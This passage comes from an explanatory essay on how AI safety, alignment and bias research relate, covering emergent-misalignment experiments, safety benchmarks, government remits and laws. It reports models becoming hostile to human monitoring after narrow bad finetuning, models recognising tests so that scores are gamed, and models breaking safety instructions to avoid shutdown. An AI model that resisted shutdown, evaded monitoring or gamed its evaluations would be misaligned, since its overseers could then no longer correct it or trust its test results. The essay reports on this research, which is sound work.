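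To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate features, each of which tends to respond to a certain kind of text. They worked in four steps:

1. They measured 2.1 million features before and after the bad training, and picked 1,000 that had become more active.
2. They strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether its answers became malicious.
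3. They weakened the most promising ones in the badly trained models to see whether the answers improved.
4. They read the texts to which those features responded most strongly.

This left ten features. The most powerful one responded to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". They propose that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from its original training text. A villain would give bad advice about cars, so the model can fit the new examples by becoming more like a villain, and it picks up the villain's other habits too.

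If this is right, the abusive web pages that worried Gehman's team also taught models how a hostile character behaves. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public parameters. They searched a million web documents for likely sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

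Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this explanation. They found that the more closely the original model's internal representation of a question resembled its representation of the training examples, the more likely the question was to draw an evil answer after training. They found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one badly trained model to another. If bad training does bring out a general villainous persona, a single monitor might detect hatred, bias and hostility together. Wang and colleagues saw their feature become more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the model's answers had changed. If Li and colleagues are right, developers will have to test each subject separately.

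### All three concerns in one experiment

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested for all three concerns at once. They gave eight models thirteen kinds of narrow bad training and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, mostly on subjects outside the training. Three of these correspond closely to the three strands. One is choosing a stereotyped answer when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. Another is writing abuse. The last, "anti-human sentiment", includes wanting power or freedom from human monitoring. These are the rates for four of the models, averaged over the thirteen kinds of training:

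| Model | Stereotyped answers, before and after | Abusive answers, before and after | Anti-human answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 10%, 73% | 2%, 65% | 0%, 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12%, 42% | 1%, 31% | 0%, 35% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2%, 3% | 5%, 10% | 0%, 7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6%, 6% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Domingues and colleagues also trained models on good answers, nearly always to the same questions, and the three rates hardly changed. This shows that the bad answers caused the damage, rather than fine-tuning itself. The eight kinds of misbehaviour also tended to rise together. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the kinds of training, a single general factor accounted for 77.5% of the variation.

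Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged zero for misalignment on eight questions from Betley's original study, but they gave more stereotyped answers than before the fine-tuning. An alignment researcher who used only those questions would have declared the models safe and missed the bias problem.

The two newest models changed least, which is encouraging but hard to interpret. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, so the fine-tuning may not have reached enough of it. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and training only once and used other language models as judges. Ministral also became less capable, which may explain part of its bad result. Generating text that expresses dislike of human monitoring is also different from trying to escape it.

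Good training seems to spread less than bad training. Wang and colleagues used fewer than 200 examples of secure code to repair a model damaged by training on insecure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. But this only undid recent damage, and some bad behaviours did not fully return to their original level. Domingues and colleagues found that training undamaged models on good answers in one field left them about as prone to stereotypes as before. Those answers were meant for comparison, not to reduce bias, so this is a weak test.

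### What a safety score measures

To know whether progress carries over, researchers need tests that measure only safety. A more capable model may score better on a safety test simply because it is better at tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how often this happens. The title is the paper's term for presenting an improvement in ability as an improvement in safety.

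They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of the tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the scores, and they used each model's result on it as its capability score.

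Next they compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety test, using Spearman's correlation:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of the models differ by one place between the two rankings, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. A correlation near 100% means the safety test mostly measures capability. A negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe. Ren and colleagues considered correlations below 40% low.

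| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Alignment: quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Alignment: which answers people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias: decisions about loans, scholarships and transplants | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Bias: preference for stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias: stereotyped guesses when facts are missing | −37.3% |
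| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | Used as a comparison for the ambiguous questions | 76.8% |

The alignment tests therefore mostly tracked ability, unlike three of the bias tests. This is an awkward result for alignment researchers, and it came from a team led by the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction. Ren and colleagues did not include a test of toxic text in their main results. The nearest equivalent is resistance to attempts to trick a model into producing harmful material. This had correlations with ability between −28% and −43%, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly less safe on this measure.

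The comparison is less damaging to alignment than it looks. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena score models on how useful their answers are, not on whether they would deceive their owners or resist correction. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is closer to those concerns, and it got worse as models became more capable (a correlation of −66.8%). A low correlation also doesn't prove that a bias test is good, since random scores would have one too. With only 26 models, correlations of around 30% could easily be due to chance.

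Newer work suggests that tests with the same label may not measure the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 tests rank models. Tests of the same ability mostly ranked models similarly, but tests labelled "bias" often did not, and neither did tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Some pairs ranked models in roughly opposite orders. A model that scores better on one bias test may therefore score no better on another. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a similar lack of agreement among safety tests for AI agents, with a typical correlation of only 0.22.

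Bias, abuse and hostility rose together after deliberately bad training, even though ordinary safety tests barely agree. Both findings can hold because such training changes a model drastically, while the models that companies release differ in many small ways. Similarly, a severe illness can make every measurement a doctor takes abnormal, even if those measurements are barely related in healthy people.

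### Which problems can a machine work on?

The quality of the tests matters more now that AI can do some of the research. AI agents have an advantage on problems with a clear score, because they can try many ideas with little effort and see which ones work.

Researchers have been able to score toxicity for years, but a low score can hide other damage. An agent told only to reduce toxicity might rediscover the methods that Xu's team tested and produce a model that is polite because it avoids a dialect. The agent would also need a score for how well the model serves people who use that dialect.

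Bias can be scored too, once somebody has chosen a measure of fairness. An agent could probably close the gap in callbacks between applicants with Black and White names. It would have had more trouble with the hospital program that Obermeyer's team studied, because the developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

Existential risk is the hardest of the three concerns to measure, because researchers can't test a catastrophe directly. They can measure parts of the risk, such as how often a model deceives people or attacks an outside system in a simulation. But a research agent that improves such a score may only have taught the model to recognise the test, which was the difficulty with Anthropic's newer models after the Mythos 5 incident. All three concerns therefore include some problems that automated research could help solve faster and others that still need human judgment.

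### Letting more people write the rules

One of those judgments is which rules a model should follow. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found concern about governance in both safety and ethics research, and people in both fields have tried asking the public what the rules should be. Bias researchers want the people a system affects to have a say in it, and alignment researchers need to know whose intentions a model should follow.

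The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* describes a Stanford workshop that brought the two fields together. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked on the off-switch problem, argued there that the mathematics of how machines game their goals is also a reason to involve more people in building AI, because if a goal leaves out somebody's interests, nothing in the goal makes the machine protect them.

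Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented an experiment using the company's method of training a model with a written list of principles. Anthropic and a partner organisation asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them. A model trained on the public's list did modestly better on tests of bias than one trained on the list Anthropic's researchers wrote. Here an alignment method slightly reduced bias, although one comparison can't show whether public participation or just the wording of the principles made the difference.

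Voting lets a majority overrule a minority on what counts as offensive. About 30 million people, roughly 9% of Americans, speak African American English, so a representative panel of 1,000 would include only about 90 of them. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind described a different approach, in which focus groups from marginalised communities in the United States drew up rules for a model. This gives a minority more influence, but somebody still has to choose the groups and decide what happens when their rules conflict.

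At the same workshop, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert said it was still unclear how to interpret the results of such training. Rules that developers apply at this stage may also come too late to remove biases a model learned in its original training. InstructGPT's unchanged bias scores are consistent with that concern, though the public's list produced a small improvement.

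## Whether the three belong under one name and one institution

The people who write rules for AI usually work for an institution whose purpose someone has to define. If a government opens an AI safety office, its definition of "safety" determines whether a woman turned down by biased software can take her complaint there. The word's meaning has changed several times in about ten years, and most of the people arguing over it have a stake in which definition is adopted.

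### How the word spread

David Krueger, a founding research director of the British government's AI institute, writes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that people who feared extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their subject respectable. He says they stretched it to cover ordinary engineering, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which uses a cleaning robot as its example, dates from this period.

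The plan worked well enough that researchers who studied everyday reliability took up the label too. One was Krueger's fellow research director, Yarin Gal, who called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher. People who feared extinction now needed another word. Some said "existential safety" and others said "alignment", meaning the problem of stopping a superintelligent system from going rogue. The meanings of these terms have since changed too. Krueger recently talked to a researcher who said, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and he thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

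After ChatGPT appeared, "safety" came to cover nearly everything that could go wrong with AI. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that people were using the term for human extinction, algorithmic bias and the diversity of the people in AI-generated pictures. The new US AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

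Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the broad meaning came first. She said that academics and the trust and safety teams of technology companies defined the subject, and that the British government then tried to narrow it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) also want a broad meaning, but they write in *What Is AI Safety?* that the narrow one is as old as the phrase. Their claim is more believable because it doesn't help their case. Nelson is right that trust and safety is the older profession, but few of its members called their work "AI safety".

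### The case for separate names

Eliezer Yudkowsky regards stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to use it for fair loans as different projects, and he thinks people reason better about different problems when each has its own name. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute similarly told Albergotti that someone worried about deepfakes should say "deepfakes". This seems right as advice to writers, because much of the confusion about how far apart safety and ethics researchers are came from studies that used "safety" for different things.

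Yudkowsky also said that most people who work on bias were scornful of extinction risk, and guessed that they were broadening every word for it to stop efforts to prevent it. He gave Albergotti no evidence for this, and if Krueger's history is correct, the people who feared extinction had broadened the word first.

Albergotti's own argument about institutions starts from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers from physical harm and which nobody expects to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions too. He thinks the officials who guard against biological weapons shouldn't also decide how diverse an image generator's pictures are, because a row over the pictures could damage the work on weapons. The comparison only partly supports him. OSHA is part of the Department of Labor, which also enforces the minimum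 wage and pays for job training, so specialists can have separate offices and still answer to the same person.

The investor Marc Andreessen made a more political objection in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He had watched social media companies write rules against hate speech and misinformation, and he thought the same kind of people were now bringing those rules to AI. He accepted that every country bans some content, but argued that once a company has a system for restricting speech, governments and pressure groups will keep asking it to restrict more. He blamed the word "alignment", which he thought had replaced "safety" among people concerned with harm to society. Krueger, another critic of the vocabulary, disagrees about what the word means and describes "alignment" as the narrower of the two terms.

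Andreessen had a point about where the rules came from. Developers borrowed toxicity classifiers from online platforms, and Google's attempt to make Gemini's images diverse produced historical inaccuracies. But a platform silences a person when it deletes their post, while a company that trains its chatbot not to praise Hitler is deciding what its own product will write. That becomes a danger to free expression if most people get their information from two or three chatbots, which was close to what he feared. His objection to speech rules doesn't apply to loss of control, because an off switch doesn't regulate speech.

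### The case for one name

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the trust and safety teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. They argued that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy from it.

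Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, put the same view more bluntly during the 2023 summit in Britain. She spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" The question was effective, but it changes the meaning of "existential". The threat is terrible for the woman, and that is a good reason for some public body to deal with it, but not necessarily for the same body to deal with runaway machines.

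Wang (2024), who discusses Harris's remark in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls safety a "boundary object", a term that groups can work together under while meaning different things by it. President Biden's executive order on AI could cover both civil rights and biological weapons because "safe" was vague enough for everyone who contributed. The vagueness causes trouble when somebody has to apply the word. Wang compares Nelson's Blueprint, which treats discrimination as a failure of safety, with SB 1047, the California bill vetoed by Governor Newsom in 2024, which addressed mass casualties and huge financial losses. A hiring program that rejects women could satisfy the bill but fail the Blueprint, and the reverse might be true of a fair model that helps somebody attack the electricity grid.

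The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini try to remove the vagueness by defining AI safety research as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. They argue that a definition should explain what the field's typical research has in common, and that using it should help to reduce harm.

Their definition does well on the first test. Most technical safety research studies existing models, and its methods work on small harms as well as large ones. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training text. If the field covered only catastrophes, it would include a study of how to remove the instructions but exclude one that used the same method on hate speech. The experiments on emergent misalignment, in which one kind of bad training made models biased, abusive and hostile to human control, are another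 reason to study these problems together.

The definition still leaves out a good deal of AI ethics, including research on who has the right to make a decision, what explanation a person deserves, and how to do justice to people a system has already harmed. Eric Loomis's complaint that he could not examine the method behind his COMPAS score would fall mostly outside AI safety under this definition, since he could be owed an explanation even if the score was correct.

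On the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare a research community that chooses projects by how much harm each would prevent with one that considers only catastrophes. They conclude that the first would prevent more harm, but this follows only because they assume that it chooses well, and a broad name doesn't ensure that. The comparison also ignores everybody outside the community. A community that leaves out bias does no harm by doing so if others study it well, and bias researchers have had their own conference since 2018. The narrow definition does damage when there is no other institution to cover what it leaves out, as when a government sets up a single institute or invites only "safety experts" to advise on a law, and they are right to worry about that case.

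They also consider the objection that work on catastrophes would lose out in a broad field. They reply that it would have to compete on its merits, and they suspect it would not come out ahead. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% will expect work on catastrophes to win easily. Merging the fields would therefore move the old argument about probabilities to grant committees, where it would be just as hard to settle.

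Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on both kinds of harm to publish in the same places, and AI companies to combine their "ethics" and "safety" teams. Combining teams carries a risk for the smaller one. Albergotti cites a Google spokesman as saying that the company moved about 90% of its Responsible Innovation team, an AI ethics group, into trust and safety. Such a move can spread the group's ideas through the company or cause them to be ignored, and outsiders usually can't tell which has happened.

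### Has the concept crept?

In psychology, "concept creep" is the gradual widening of what words for harm mean. "Bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The word now also covers new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work, and milder ones, such as a single unkind act. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the meaning of "safety" has widened in both ways.

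They start from the definition that engineers use for aircraft and power stations, which is that a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They say that systemic injustice and existential risk both extend this definition to new kinds of harm, while concern about chatbots that leave people anxious or lonely extends it to milder harm. This makes it harder to argue that the word "safety" belongs to one side and that the other has taken it.

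But the engineers' definition divides the subject differently from the way Fearnley and Habli suggest, because each strand has a part that an engineer of the 1970s would have recognised as a safety problem. Extinction is the largest possible harm to human health, so a machine that might cause it would clearly count as unsafe. So would some biased systems, such as the hospital program that endangered sick Black patients by passing over them. The definition excludes an unfair mortgage refusal, as well as a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control of their affairs.

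Fearnley and Habli don't say whether widening the meaning of "safety" is good overall. It encourages developers to look for more kinds of harm and forces them to state which ones they claim to have prevented. It also causes quarrels and can make the word useless. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli advise researchers and policymakers to say which meaning they are using. That would help readers, but a minister with one budget would still have to choose which concerns to fund.

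### What public bodies cover

Official remits have changed quickly, and bias has been the easiest of the three concerns to drop:

| Body | Loss of control | Bias | Disinformation or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute, since February 2025 | Yes | No | Research on persuasion |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
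| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| UN scientific panel, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the British institute, said that it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, attack computer networks, commit fraud and sexually abuse children. Loss of control remained part of its work, since Kyle wrote that some risks might come from the models themselves.

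The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports two of the reactions. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to deal with bias, and warned that more scandals could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact feared that decisions about training data would pass to the most powerful internet companies. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, was concerned instead that the government agency would be working with the Ministry of Defence's scientists. She warned that superficial checks in the name of security could lead to military systems being approved before they were ready.

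Kyle answered Birtwistle's question by saying that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, partly through a grant competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The competition had offered up to £400,000 when it opened in 2023, while the task force that grew into the institute began with £100 million. These sums exaggerate the difference in total effort, because regulators also enforce discrimination law, but the better-funded programme had clearly dropped bias. It had only partly dropped disinformation, since the institute's researchers went on to help run the largest experiments on AI persuasion.

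The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope for a different reason. After consulting widely, Bengio and colleagues chose to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI, where they thought the evidence was most uncertain and a careful review most useful. They acknowledge in a footnote that this leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. They expected a new United Nations panel, among others, to deal with such subjects. This division of work is sensible if the panel covers its part.

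The UN panel has 40 members, and its two co-chairs come from different strands. One is Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report. The other is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021 and has spent years fighting online disinformation. The panel's first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out in July and covers all three concerns. The panel warned of a lack of reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It cited laboratory tests in which models broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, the kind of behaviour that Omohundro predicted in 2008.

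The panel gave false content and persuasion a long section and discrimination much less space. In a single short paragraph of the section on human rights, it notes that biased AI can lead to discrimination, that this is illegal in most jurisdictions, and that children, women and racial minorities are often among the victims. The panel wrote far more about another kind of unequal treatment, AI that works badly in most of the world's 7,000 or so languages. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned a sentence telling a patient about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. Researchers on bias have concentrated on American courts, employers and hospitals, so they could easily miss an error like this.

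The panel was less careful about disinformation. It stated that deepfakes have heavily influenced elections in documented cases, but it acknowledges that experts dispute the main examples. It also says that scientists understand poorly how individual conversations with AI could lead to a general loss of shared truth. The panel's remit is broad, but the General Assembly limited it to civilian uses of AI, so it does not cover autonomous weapons.

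### Washington changes the meaning of "bias"

In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The next month *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the US AI Safety Institute, had rewritten its instructions to outside research partners. NIST had dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". In June the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

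President Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July. Under the plan, NIST is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. On the same day, Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. One of the order's examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founding fathers.

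"Bias" therefore stayed on the government's list, but it now mostly meant a slant towards the left rather than worse treatment of women or Black people. Krueger notes that studies have found language models to be biased against conservatives, and he thinks this should make bias a concern for both parties. Researchers can also easily test for both kinds of bias in the same way, by changing one detail on a résumé, such as swapping a Black name for a White one or a Republican volunteer job for a Democratic one.

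Research on severe dangers fared better. The Action Plan called for more work on understanding and controlling AI systems, and assigned the renamed centre to test advanced models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Albergotti had feared in 2024 that a political fight over bias would hurt the work on weapons risks, but when the fight came, it mostly hurt work on bias and misinformation.

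Existential risk researchers did lose the word "safety." Krueger says that the Trump administration and technology interests have used its link to "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He thinks this was easier because racial and gender bias were among the first things developers tried to train out of language models. "Security" is an imperfect replacement because it implies an enemy, which fits weapons and hackers better than a machine that does harm while carrying out its owner's instructions.

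### Catastrophe laws and bias laws in the states

American states have passed both kinds of law, and the laws on catastrophe have faced fewer obstacles. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027.

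SB 53 calls a risk catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several listed ways. These include help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that escapes its developer's control. Suppose a biased program for sorting emergency patients causes one extra death a year at each of 100 hospitals. The deaths each year would be twice the threshold, but SB 53 would not apply, because they come from separate incidents and from a kind of failure the law does not list.

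Colorado passed the best-known American law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing and medical care. Legislators postponed it in 2025. That December, President Trump singled it out in an order against state regulation of AI, saying it might force models to produce false results. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower one that relies mainly on telling people about automated decisions. Virginia's governor had vetoed a similar bill in 2025.

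Other bias laws survived. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and Texas has banned AI systems built to discriminate. The Texas law would not have helped the patients in Obermeyer's study, because the hospital program discriminated against them by mistake.

The number of opponents each law faced and the reach of older laws explain this difference more simply than the idea that legislators care more about extinction than about unfair treatment. SB 53 and RAISE apply to a handful of very rich companies, several of which were already publishing the kind of plan these laws require. Colorado's law applied to banks, landlords, hospitals and employers across the state, so many more people opposed it. Older discrimination laws also cover biased hiring programs, and Workday has been sued under them, whereas few older laws required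 anybody to plan for a model that escapes control.

### What companies put in their frameworks

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Most of these frameworks leave out discrimination, but companies disagree about whether to include persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracked and said it would handle it through its rules for users and for the model's behaviour. That September, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a scale that could do severe harm.

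Companies can still address subjects that their frameworks leave out. They publish the results of bias tests when they release models, and they ban hate speech in their terms of use. In the frameworks, they also promise to take specific precautions once a model crosses a threshold, which may include delaying its release. They have usually made no such promise about a new model found to have a serious bias.

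### Working together without agreeing

People can support the same policy without sharing a name or a philosophy. In 2021 the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that people worried about present AI and people worried about future AI should look for "incompletely theorized agreements". The term, which they took from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, refers to agreements on what to do among people who disagree on why, as when a Christian, a hunter and a biologist all vote to protect the same wetland.

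Whistleblower protection is a promising cause for bias researchers and alignment researchers to share. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper about the harms of language models, and an alignment researcher could lose theirs for warning that a model deceives its testers. Both would benefit from a law that stopped companies from punishing employees who raise such concerns. SB 53 offers this protection, but mainly to employees who report catastrophic dangers. Someone who reported that a medical program was passing over Black patients would have to rely on other laws. The two groups could campaign together to extend the protection without settling which danger is worse.

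Such agreements work best for measures that cost little or serve everyone, such as whistleblower protection, access to models for outside researchers and public records of incidents. They are less useful when there is a fixed sum to divide. They can also fail when circumstances change. If a developer paused work on more powerful models, many alignment researchers would be satisfied, but the pause would not help the people whom its existing models treat unfairly.

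The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives each concern its own part of one law, so legislators did not have to decide which part was really about safety. One part sets rules for software used in sensitive decisions such as hiring, including checks for bias in the data. Another covers the most capable general models, and the code of practice for their developers lists four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. National authorities enforce the rules for most hiring software, and a central AI Office enforces those for the general models.

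Researchers have their own joint body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Its president is Stuart Russell, who helped to develop the off-switch problem. Its name includes both "safe" and "ethical", the words the two camps favour, and it invites both to the same meetings, much as Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend. The association has no power over budgets or laws, and the two camps can easily attend the same conference without mixing. In a few years, somebody could use Roytburg and Miller's method to check whether the safety and ethics researchers who met there went on to write papers together.
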